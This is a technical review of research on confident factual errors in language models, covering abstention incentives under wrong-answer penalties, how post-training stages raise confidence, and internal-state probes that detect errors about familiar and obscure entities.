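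A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model has an incentive to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). This is the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues, written in terms of the penalty. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. At 70%, the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, and at 80% it is 0.2. An example in their paper wrongly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to about 67%.

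The same rule shows why a model could guess more often about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones. Declining is better only when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 2% for an unseen entity and 30% for a moderately familiar one. The penalty must then exceed about 0.02 points to deter a guess about the unseen entity, and about 0.43 to deter a guess about the moderately familiar one. If post-training has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1, a model that judges its chances correctly will decline questions about unseen entities, answer those about moderately familiar ones, and get 70% of those answers wrong.

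This would produce a peak in error per question without any miscalibration. GPT-4 fits this pattern better than Llama 2 in the Head-to-Tail test, because GPT-4 declined mainly on obscure entities, while Llama 2 declined about half the questions at every level of popularity. However, this is only an argument about incentives and does not show how closely any developer's training follows test scores. The errors it predicts would also be unconfident by any measure of probability, since the model in the example is only 30% sure. They would be confident errors only if post-training also raised the model's confidence in unreliable answers.

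### Confident errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared confident errors in base and post-trained versions of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 12,509 questions from PopQA, where most subjects are obscure, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, where most are better known. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. For a three-token name, the product of the probabilities must then be at least 0.86. The prompt asked only for a name, so it did not invite the models to decline. Two people checked 500 of the confident errors and judged that 493 were in fact false.

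If a model is calibrated at every level of popularity, at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence can be wrong. The base models were well within that limit, each making 38 to 104 confident errors on more than 22,000 questions. The post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

The exact figures are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The post-trained Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises in the breakdown by question set. In both sets of results, confident errors increased at least tenfold in every model. The breakdown can also be used to calculate the share of wrong answers that were confident, which is the factor with the fewest direct measurements.

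| Share of wrong answers that were confident | PopQA, base | PopQA, post-trained | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 15.2% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 9.7% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

Before post-training, the five models were about equally likely to be confident in a wrong answer on PopQA and on TriviaQA. Afterwards, all five were more likely to be confident in a wrong answer on PopQA than on TriviaQA, by a third to three fifths. Post-training therefore seems to have raised confidence in wrong answers more for obscure facts than for well-known ones. TriviaQA's questions are longer and more varied than PopQA's, which could account for some of the difference.

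Huang and colleagues report that, within PopQA, confident errors peaked for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. If this holds up, it is unusually direct support for the claim that models make more confident errors about moderately familiar entities than about unseen ones. The models had little opportunity to decline, and the error rate per answer normally falls as subjects become better known. Confident errors could then be more common in this range than below it only if a larger share of the wrong answers were confident, which the claim requires when a model always answers.

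There are reasons to be cautious about this peak. The range is very wide, from subjects that hardly anyone looks up to fairly well-known ones, and the paper gives the rates only in a graph. It also describes the result as a concentration of errors, but a range containing most of the questions would contain most of the errors even if the error rate were the same at every level of popularity. PopQA has no group of unseen entities for comparison.

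When the researchers asked again with moderate randomness, Mistral-7B also repeated its confident errors about 68% of the time, and Qwen3-8B about 72%. Such errors would count as confident whether confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers or by answer probability.

### Which stage of post-training raises confidence

Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, one of a few open model series whose developers publish the versions from each stage of training. It starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and its last stage rewards replies that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Answers stayed close to three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length hardly affect the comparison.

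| After this stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 96% |
| Imitating example replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Rewards from automatic checks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

Post-training made this model more confident about nearly everything. Confident errors rose at every stage and ended up 13.5 times as common as in the base model. But confident correct answers almost quadrupled, and they account for more than four fifths of the added confident answers. The model's calibration got worse, because at least 95% of its confident answers should have been correct, but only 87% were.

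The first stage also raised confident errors, though Nakkiran and colleagues found a model at that stage fairly well calibrated. The two results are compatible because 92% correct is only slightly overconfident. In a second series, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors appeared to fall from 186 to 13 at the first stage, but the replies had become full sentences, and their many ordinary words lowered the average probability below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, the first-stage model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

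Preference training has a property that explains why it can keep raising confidence. A common form of it, direct preference optimisation, calculates a gap Δ, which is how much more the model has come to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one since this training began. The loss changes with the gap according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which is always between 0 and 1. The slope is negative for every Δ, so widening the gap always reduces the loss, however wide it already is. In pretraining the loss is lowest when the probability matches the real frequency. Preference training on a fixed pair of replies has no such stopping point.

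Huang and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same preferences. Between the first and eighth passes, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then limited how wide a gap the training would reward, with a stricter limit where the model had initially been less certain. With the limit, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, 35% fewer than without it, and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that unlimited gaps cause confident errors under heavy training. After a single pass, the limit removed only 2.4% of confident errors, so unlimited gaps explain less of the problem in models with only light preference training.

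Part of the increase comes from the conversational format, in which markers around the question show who is speaking. Without these markers, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B. The totals were still 4 to 14 times those of the base models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the effect. The Llama result seems to conflict with that conclusion, because most of the increase disappeared. The prompt without markers also left out the worked examples and the instruction to give only a name, which the base models had received, so it changed more than the format.

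### How far down the correct answer ranks

When a model is confidently wrong, the correct answer may have been a close second or almost absent. Huang and colleagues checked where the correct answer's first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced.

| Confident errors | Mistral-7B, PopQA | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank of the correct answer | 42 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
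| Correct answer in the top 5 | 21% | 46% | 28% | 56% |
| Correct answer below the top 100 | 35% | 8% | 19% | 6% |

The correct answer was often among the leading candidates for common facts but usually not for obscure ones, which suggests that the model lacked the obscure facts and produced something plausible instead. These errors fit the description of a half-known entity, whereas many TriviaQA errors look more like a wrong choice between things the model knew.

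However, a high rank is weak evidence of knowledge. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, but few could plausibly begin a person's or city's name, so a correct answer can rank in the top 50 even if the model hasn't learned it. Even when the correct token was among the next four candidates, its probability was typically about 100 to 200 times lower than the wrong token's.

An older study, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar measurements. It used Sun and colleagues' question set and found that the correct answer often ranked high when a model gave a wrong one or replied "unsure". On general questions, Llama 3 8B's first choice matched the correct answer 17% of the time, but one of its top five did so 58% of the time. One of the top 100 matched for 91% of questions about well-known entities (the head) and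 87% of those about obscure ones (the tail). This suggests that the model stores obscure facts nearly as well as famous ones but fails to express them.

The matching test was far too loose to support that conclusion. A token counted as a match if it shared any three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "and" would match "Netherlands". Among 100 tokens, such a match is likely to occur by chance for both well-known (head) and obscure (tail) facts.

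Tao and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they stopped models from producing "unsure". On general questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B roughly doubled in every band, from 11.2% to 23.0% in the head, from 8.7% to 18.1% in the torso and from 6.0% to 12.7% in the tail. On films, it rose by 5 to 6 points in the head and torso but by only 0.6 points in the tail. The model had therefore been declining some questions about better-known films that it could answer correctly, but almost none about obscure films. If post-training made a model less willing to decline, the model would give a few more correct answers about moderately familiar films, along with more wrong ones, but would gain almost no correct answers about obscure films.

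### Confidence in the model's own answers

Post-training also affects the confidence a model states when asked. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models, in base and post-trained form, on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The average expected calibration error, based on answer probabilities, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the conversational format, and 0.22 with it. Here the weights clearly mattered more than the format, unlike in Llama 3 8B's free answers.

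The researchers then showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's earlier reply. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage and 27 when it gave a verbal rating such as "high". The June 2026 study found smaller differences in the same direction for GPT-5.2, at 8, 11 and 22 points.

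The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's reply in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Three out of four were wrong, and the models would probably have rejected many of them. Models therefore seem to be more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn. When the researchers removed the options and used free-form questions, the differences were 8 to 20 points.

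Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not sort questions by popularity, but their finding affects how to read studies that do. Many testers ask for a confidence rating right after the model has answered, which is when the rating is inflated. If a study uses a cut-off to define confident errors, even uniform inflation could create or hide a peak. For example, if a model without inflation would rate its wrong answers at 60% for unseen entities and 75% for moderately familiar ones, neither group would contain confident errors under a cut-off of 80%. If inflation added 18 points to both ratings, all the errors about moderately familiar entities would count as confident, but none of those about unseen entities would.

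### How much current models differ in declining

AA-Omniscience tests how models behave when the scoring penalises wrong guesses. It gives models 6,000 difficult questions with instructions to answer only if they are confident, and subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% sure. In the November 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

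| November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer far more often than the other models and so gave the fewest wrong answers. When it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right, so it was attempting many questions that it had less than an even chance of getting right. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for leading models, which makes every model look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions.

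Newer models score much higher. Claude Fable 5.1's net score on the revised version of October 2026 is about ten times the best score in November 2025, which was 4.8. Newer models still differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. When they don't know the answer, Fable 5.1 usually gives a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always declines.

The benchmark groups its questions by subject, such as law or software engineering, rather than by entity popularity, so its scores do not show whether a model declines to answer mainly when asked about obscure entities.

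## Whether a model's internal signals separate familiar errors from correct answers

A developer could train a model to decline more selectively if its internal state showed that an answer was about to be wrong. Known-entity features show only that a name is familiar, so they do not help when the model gets a fact wrong about a familiar entity. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of internal signals and concluded that they mainly show whether a model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

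### Blocking the subject's name

The researchers turned Wikidata facts into 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed each sentence with the most probable tokens.

Models usually recall a fact like this in three steps. Early layers gather information about the person at the tokens of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. To find out whether a wrong answer depended on the name, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the name's tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities *P* and the probabilities *Q* with the name blocked:

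$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

*v* runs over the possible tokens, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%. The divergence is 0.53 if blocking the subject reverses these probabilities, but only about 0.01 if it changes them to 80% and 20%.

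A wrong answer counts as an associated error if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. The paper's example of an associated error is a model giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the model is using a real link between him and the city. Giving Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston is an unassociated error, because the model has no information about her and has only produced a plausible city.

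Llama completed 29% of the sentences correctly, made associated errors on 11% and made unassociated errors on 60%. Mistral's figures were 27%, 10% and 62%.

### Associated errors by popularity

The researchers then sorted the subjects into three popularity bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. They state Llama's results for the lowest and highest bands but show the middle band's only in a chart. The totals for all prompts allow an estimate of the middle band's results, assuming the three bands are equal in size.

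| Llama 3 8B | Lowest band | Middle band (estimate) | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 29% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 52% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 27% | 29% |

On this estimate, associated errors are most common in the middle band. They would be most common in the highest band instead if the lowest band held less than about a fifth of the prompts.

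For every 100 correct answers, Llama made 20 associated errors in the lowest popularity band, 27 in the highest, and 40 overall. Provided the bands cover all the prompts, it must have made more than 40 in the middle band, whatever the bands' sizes. Relative to correct answers, these recall-like errors were therefore most common for moderately popular people.

These results matter for the claim about half-known entities because associated errors also tend to be confident. The models concentrated probability on a few tokens for both correct answers and associated errors, but spread it over many for unassociated errors. Because base models rarely decline to answer, the claim requires a growing share of their errors to be confident. The results meet this requirement if associated errors stand in for confident ones. Between the lowest and highest bands, the error rate fell from 95% to 48%, but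 the associated share of errors rose almost thirtyfold, so associated errors became 14 times as common.

This supports the narrow claim that confident errors increase with familiarity among obscure entities, though the lowest band consists of people with Wikidata entries, not unseen entities. The evidence that these errors decrease among famous entities is weaker. Associated errors were still frequent in the highest band, but this may not contradict the claim about moderately familiar entities. Llama got almost half the questions in that band wrong, probably because the parents or spouses of many of these people seldom appeared in the training text. A separate band for the few people whose families are widely documented would show whether associated errors eventually become rare.

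### What the cut-off builds in

The cut-off for counting an error as associated is strict. If the divergences of correct answers are spread evenly around their average, half of those answers would fall below it. A lower cut-off would move errors from the unassociated group to the associated one in every band. Cheang and colleagues do not report how the counts by popularity change with the cut-off, so the figures of 1% and 29% are better read as a contrast than as measurements of how many errors draw on learned associations.

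The labels also depend on the model's confidence. Blocking the subject's name forces the model to predict names or dates that are common in general. This changes the prediction a lot if the model had put 90% probability on one unusual name, but little if the prediction was already spread over many common names. The method therefore tends to label confident errors as associated, which creates some of the link between association and confidence.

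Clues in the name, such as an informative surname, rarely produced a divergence above the cut-off, because only 1% of prompts in the lowest band led to associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to affect associated errors more than unassociated ones, because they had used the same operation to sort errors into the two groups. They therefore also corrupted the model's internal states at the name and at the end of the prompt. Both changes affected associated errors about as strongly as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less. This makes it unlikely that associated errors resemble correct answers only because of how the errors were labelled.

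### How well detectors work

An error detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually judge detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. At 0.69, a detector puts 31 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

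Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on three internal signals: the model's state at the last token of the subject's name, its attention to the name, and its state at the end of the prompt. They compared the probes with two single numbers, the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 new ones of each kind.

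| AUROC | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

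Answer probability did not help identify associated errors. The probes did somewhat better, so the internal states contain a little information about truth that the probability does not, but not enough for practical use. With a cut-off of 0.9, the best probe for Llama detected 84% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. The corresponding probe for associated errors detected 43% of them and wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers. Lowering its cut-off to 0.1 increased these figures to 70% and 42%. Agreement between repeated answers did no better, with an AUROC of about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

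The AUROC of 0.48 for page views means that Llama's associated errors concerned people about as popular as those in its correct answers. The estimates in the popularity table would imply an AUROC of about 0.59 if everyone within a band were equally popular. The real peak in associated errors in the middle band is therefore probably smaller than estimated, or the bands differ in size.

The internal states help explain why unassociated errors are easier to detect. At the 25th of Llama's 32 layers, the states behind different unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (identical directions would score 1), while the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors. When a model has no information about a person, it seems to enter much the same state whoever the person is, and a probe can learn to recognise that state. If the model has some information,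 its state depends on the person, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The same difference limits what refusal training can do. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts on which it had made one type of error and to keep its original answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. They then tested it on new prompts.

After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it had previously answered correctly. It therefore did not learn to tell associated errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals of such prompts only to 33%. Both runs made one pass over 2,000 examples and changed only a small set of added weights, so heavier training might achieve more.

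Applying the refusal rates from the first run to the popularity bands shows how this kind of training could create a peak. The projection assumes the rates are the same in every band and uses the estimated figures for the middle band.

| Projection for Llama 3 8B | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per question before training | 95% | 71% | 48% |
| Error per question after training | 18% | 23% | 16% |
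| Associated errors per question after training | 1% | 14% | 10% |

Before training, errors fall steadily as people become more popular. After training, errors peak in the middle of the popularity range, because the model has learned to decline mainly when it knows nothing. This peak is only a few points high and depends on the estimate, but the changes in the lowest and highest popularity bands do not depend on it. Errors are twice as common in the lowest band as in the highest before training, and about equally common afterwards. In the highest band, associated errors rise from 29% to 62% of all errors, so most of the remaining errors are ones that detectors miss.

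In experiments with informative surnames, Wang and colleagues found that refusal-trained models declined less often for unknown people and became less accurate about known ones.

### An older study of facts the model knows

Jiang, Qi and colleagues reached apparently different conclusions about both popularity and detection. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), they asked Llama 2 7B Chat for the same fact in several wordings and studied facts that it got right with some wordings but not others. They sorted about 200 failures by hand into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. Wrong names made up 55% of failures for subjects with fewer than 10,000 page views a year, 55% for those with over a million, and 52% for the two groups in between. They found no significant relation between popularity and type of error.

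This is not strong evidence against the results for associated errors. A wrong name can be associated or unassociated, so the share of wrong names could stay constant while the mix of the two changed a lot. Each popularity group also had only about 50 failures, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Finally, the sample included only facts the model answered correctly in at least one wording, which excluded the facts it had never learned. Those facts cause most errors about obscure people.

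Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier on how the probability of the model's chosen token changed from layer to layer. It distinguished correct from failed answers with 88% accuracy, which seems to conflict with the poor detection of associated errors. But nearly half of the hand-sorted failures were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant replies, and a reply that begins "not clear from" is much easier to tell from a correct name than a wrong name is. The researchers also shuffled all the examples before setting a fifth aside for testing, so different wordings of the same fact could appear in both training and test data. Accuracy on confident wrong names alone may be considerably lower.

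### When the right answer is still inside

A model that answers wrongly may still represent the right answer internally. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Ruscio and Thompson looked for the correct answer's first token in the middle layers of open models as they answered PopQA questions. They counted the answer as readable if its first token outscored those of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. In a substantial share of failures, the correct answer was readable but the model produced a different token.

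The choice depends on a margin between two scores:

$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

Here *z* is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the rival is the highest-scoring alternative. A negative margin means the first token is wrong. In most of the models, raising the internal support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers made it the top-scoring token in most failures. Removing a component linked to token frequency rarely recovered the answer, so a simple preference for common words does not explain most of these errors.

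The researchers had to know the correct answer to look for it and strengthen it, so these findings do not provide an error detector. Most of the full answers also remained wrong after the researchers corrected the first token. When a name has several tokens, the correct first token may be little more than a common first name.

Calderon and Yona, at Google Research, make a stronger claim about larger models in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), where they report that frontier models encode nearly all facts but fail to recall many of them. In such models, the facts about a half-known entity may more often be stored but hard to retrieve. An internal signal that the model knows about the subject would then be present for many wrong answers as well as right ones, as it is for associated errors.

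### Other detectors and larger models

Some researchers report much better detection from internal states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) describes a signal of truthfulness in three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on four general sets of true and false statements or answers. The signal was strongest in the middle or later layers. More complex probes rarely beat linear ones by more than 0.01 AUROC.

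A detector can score well overall and still be poor at detecting familiar errors. Its AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each type, weighted by how common the type is. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall. One of the four question sets, TruthfulQA, tests common misconceptions, which probably involve strong learned associations. But a model's training data may include corrections of those misconceptions, and is unlikely to include corrections of a wrong answer about an actor's mother.

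How much internal states help also depends on what they are compared with. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from all the information available in a model's output and then added the model's internal states. This raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Cheang and colleagues compared their probes with single numbers such as answer probability, so a stronger output-based detector might match their probes' modest advantage on associated errors.

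Their results come from two small base models and four types of fact about people. But Wang and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, probes of internal states in two larger, post-trained models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also became worse at detecting errors as Wikipedia overlap increased. In the fifth of answers with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues measured overlap in Wikipedia, not inside the models, so this result does not depend on the cut-off used to label associated errors.

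Methods for reducing errors can have the same weakness. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors by whether the model has the correct knowledge and how certain it is. Some of the methods it evaluates work well on average but fail disproportionately on errors that a model makes with certainty despite having the correct knowledge.
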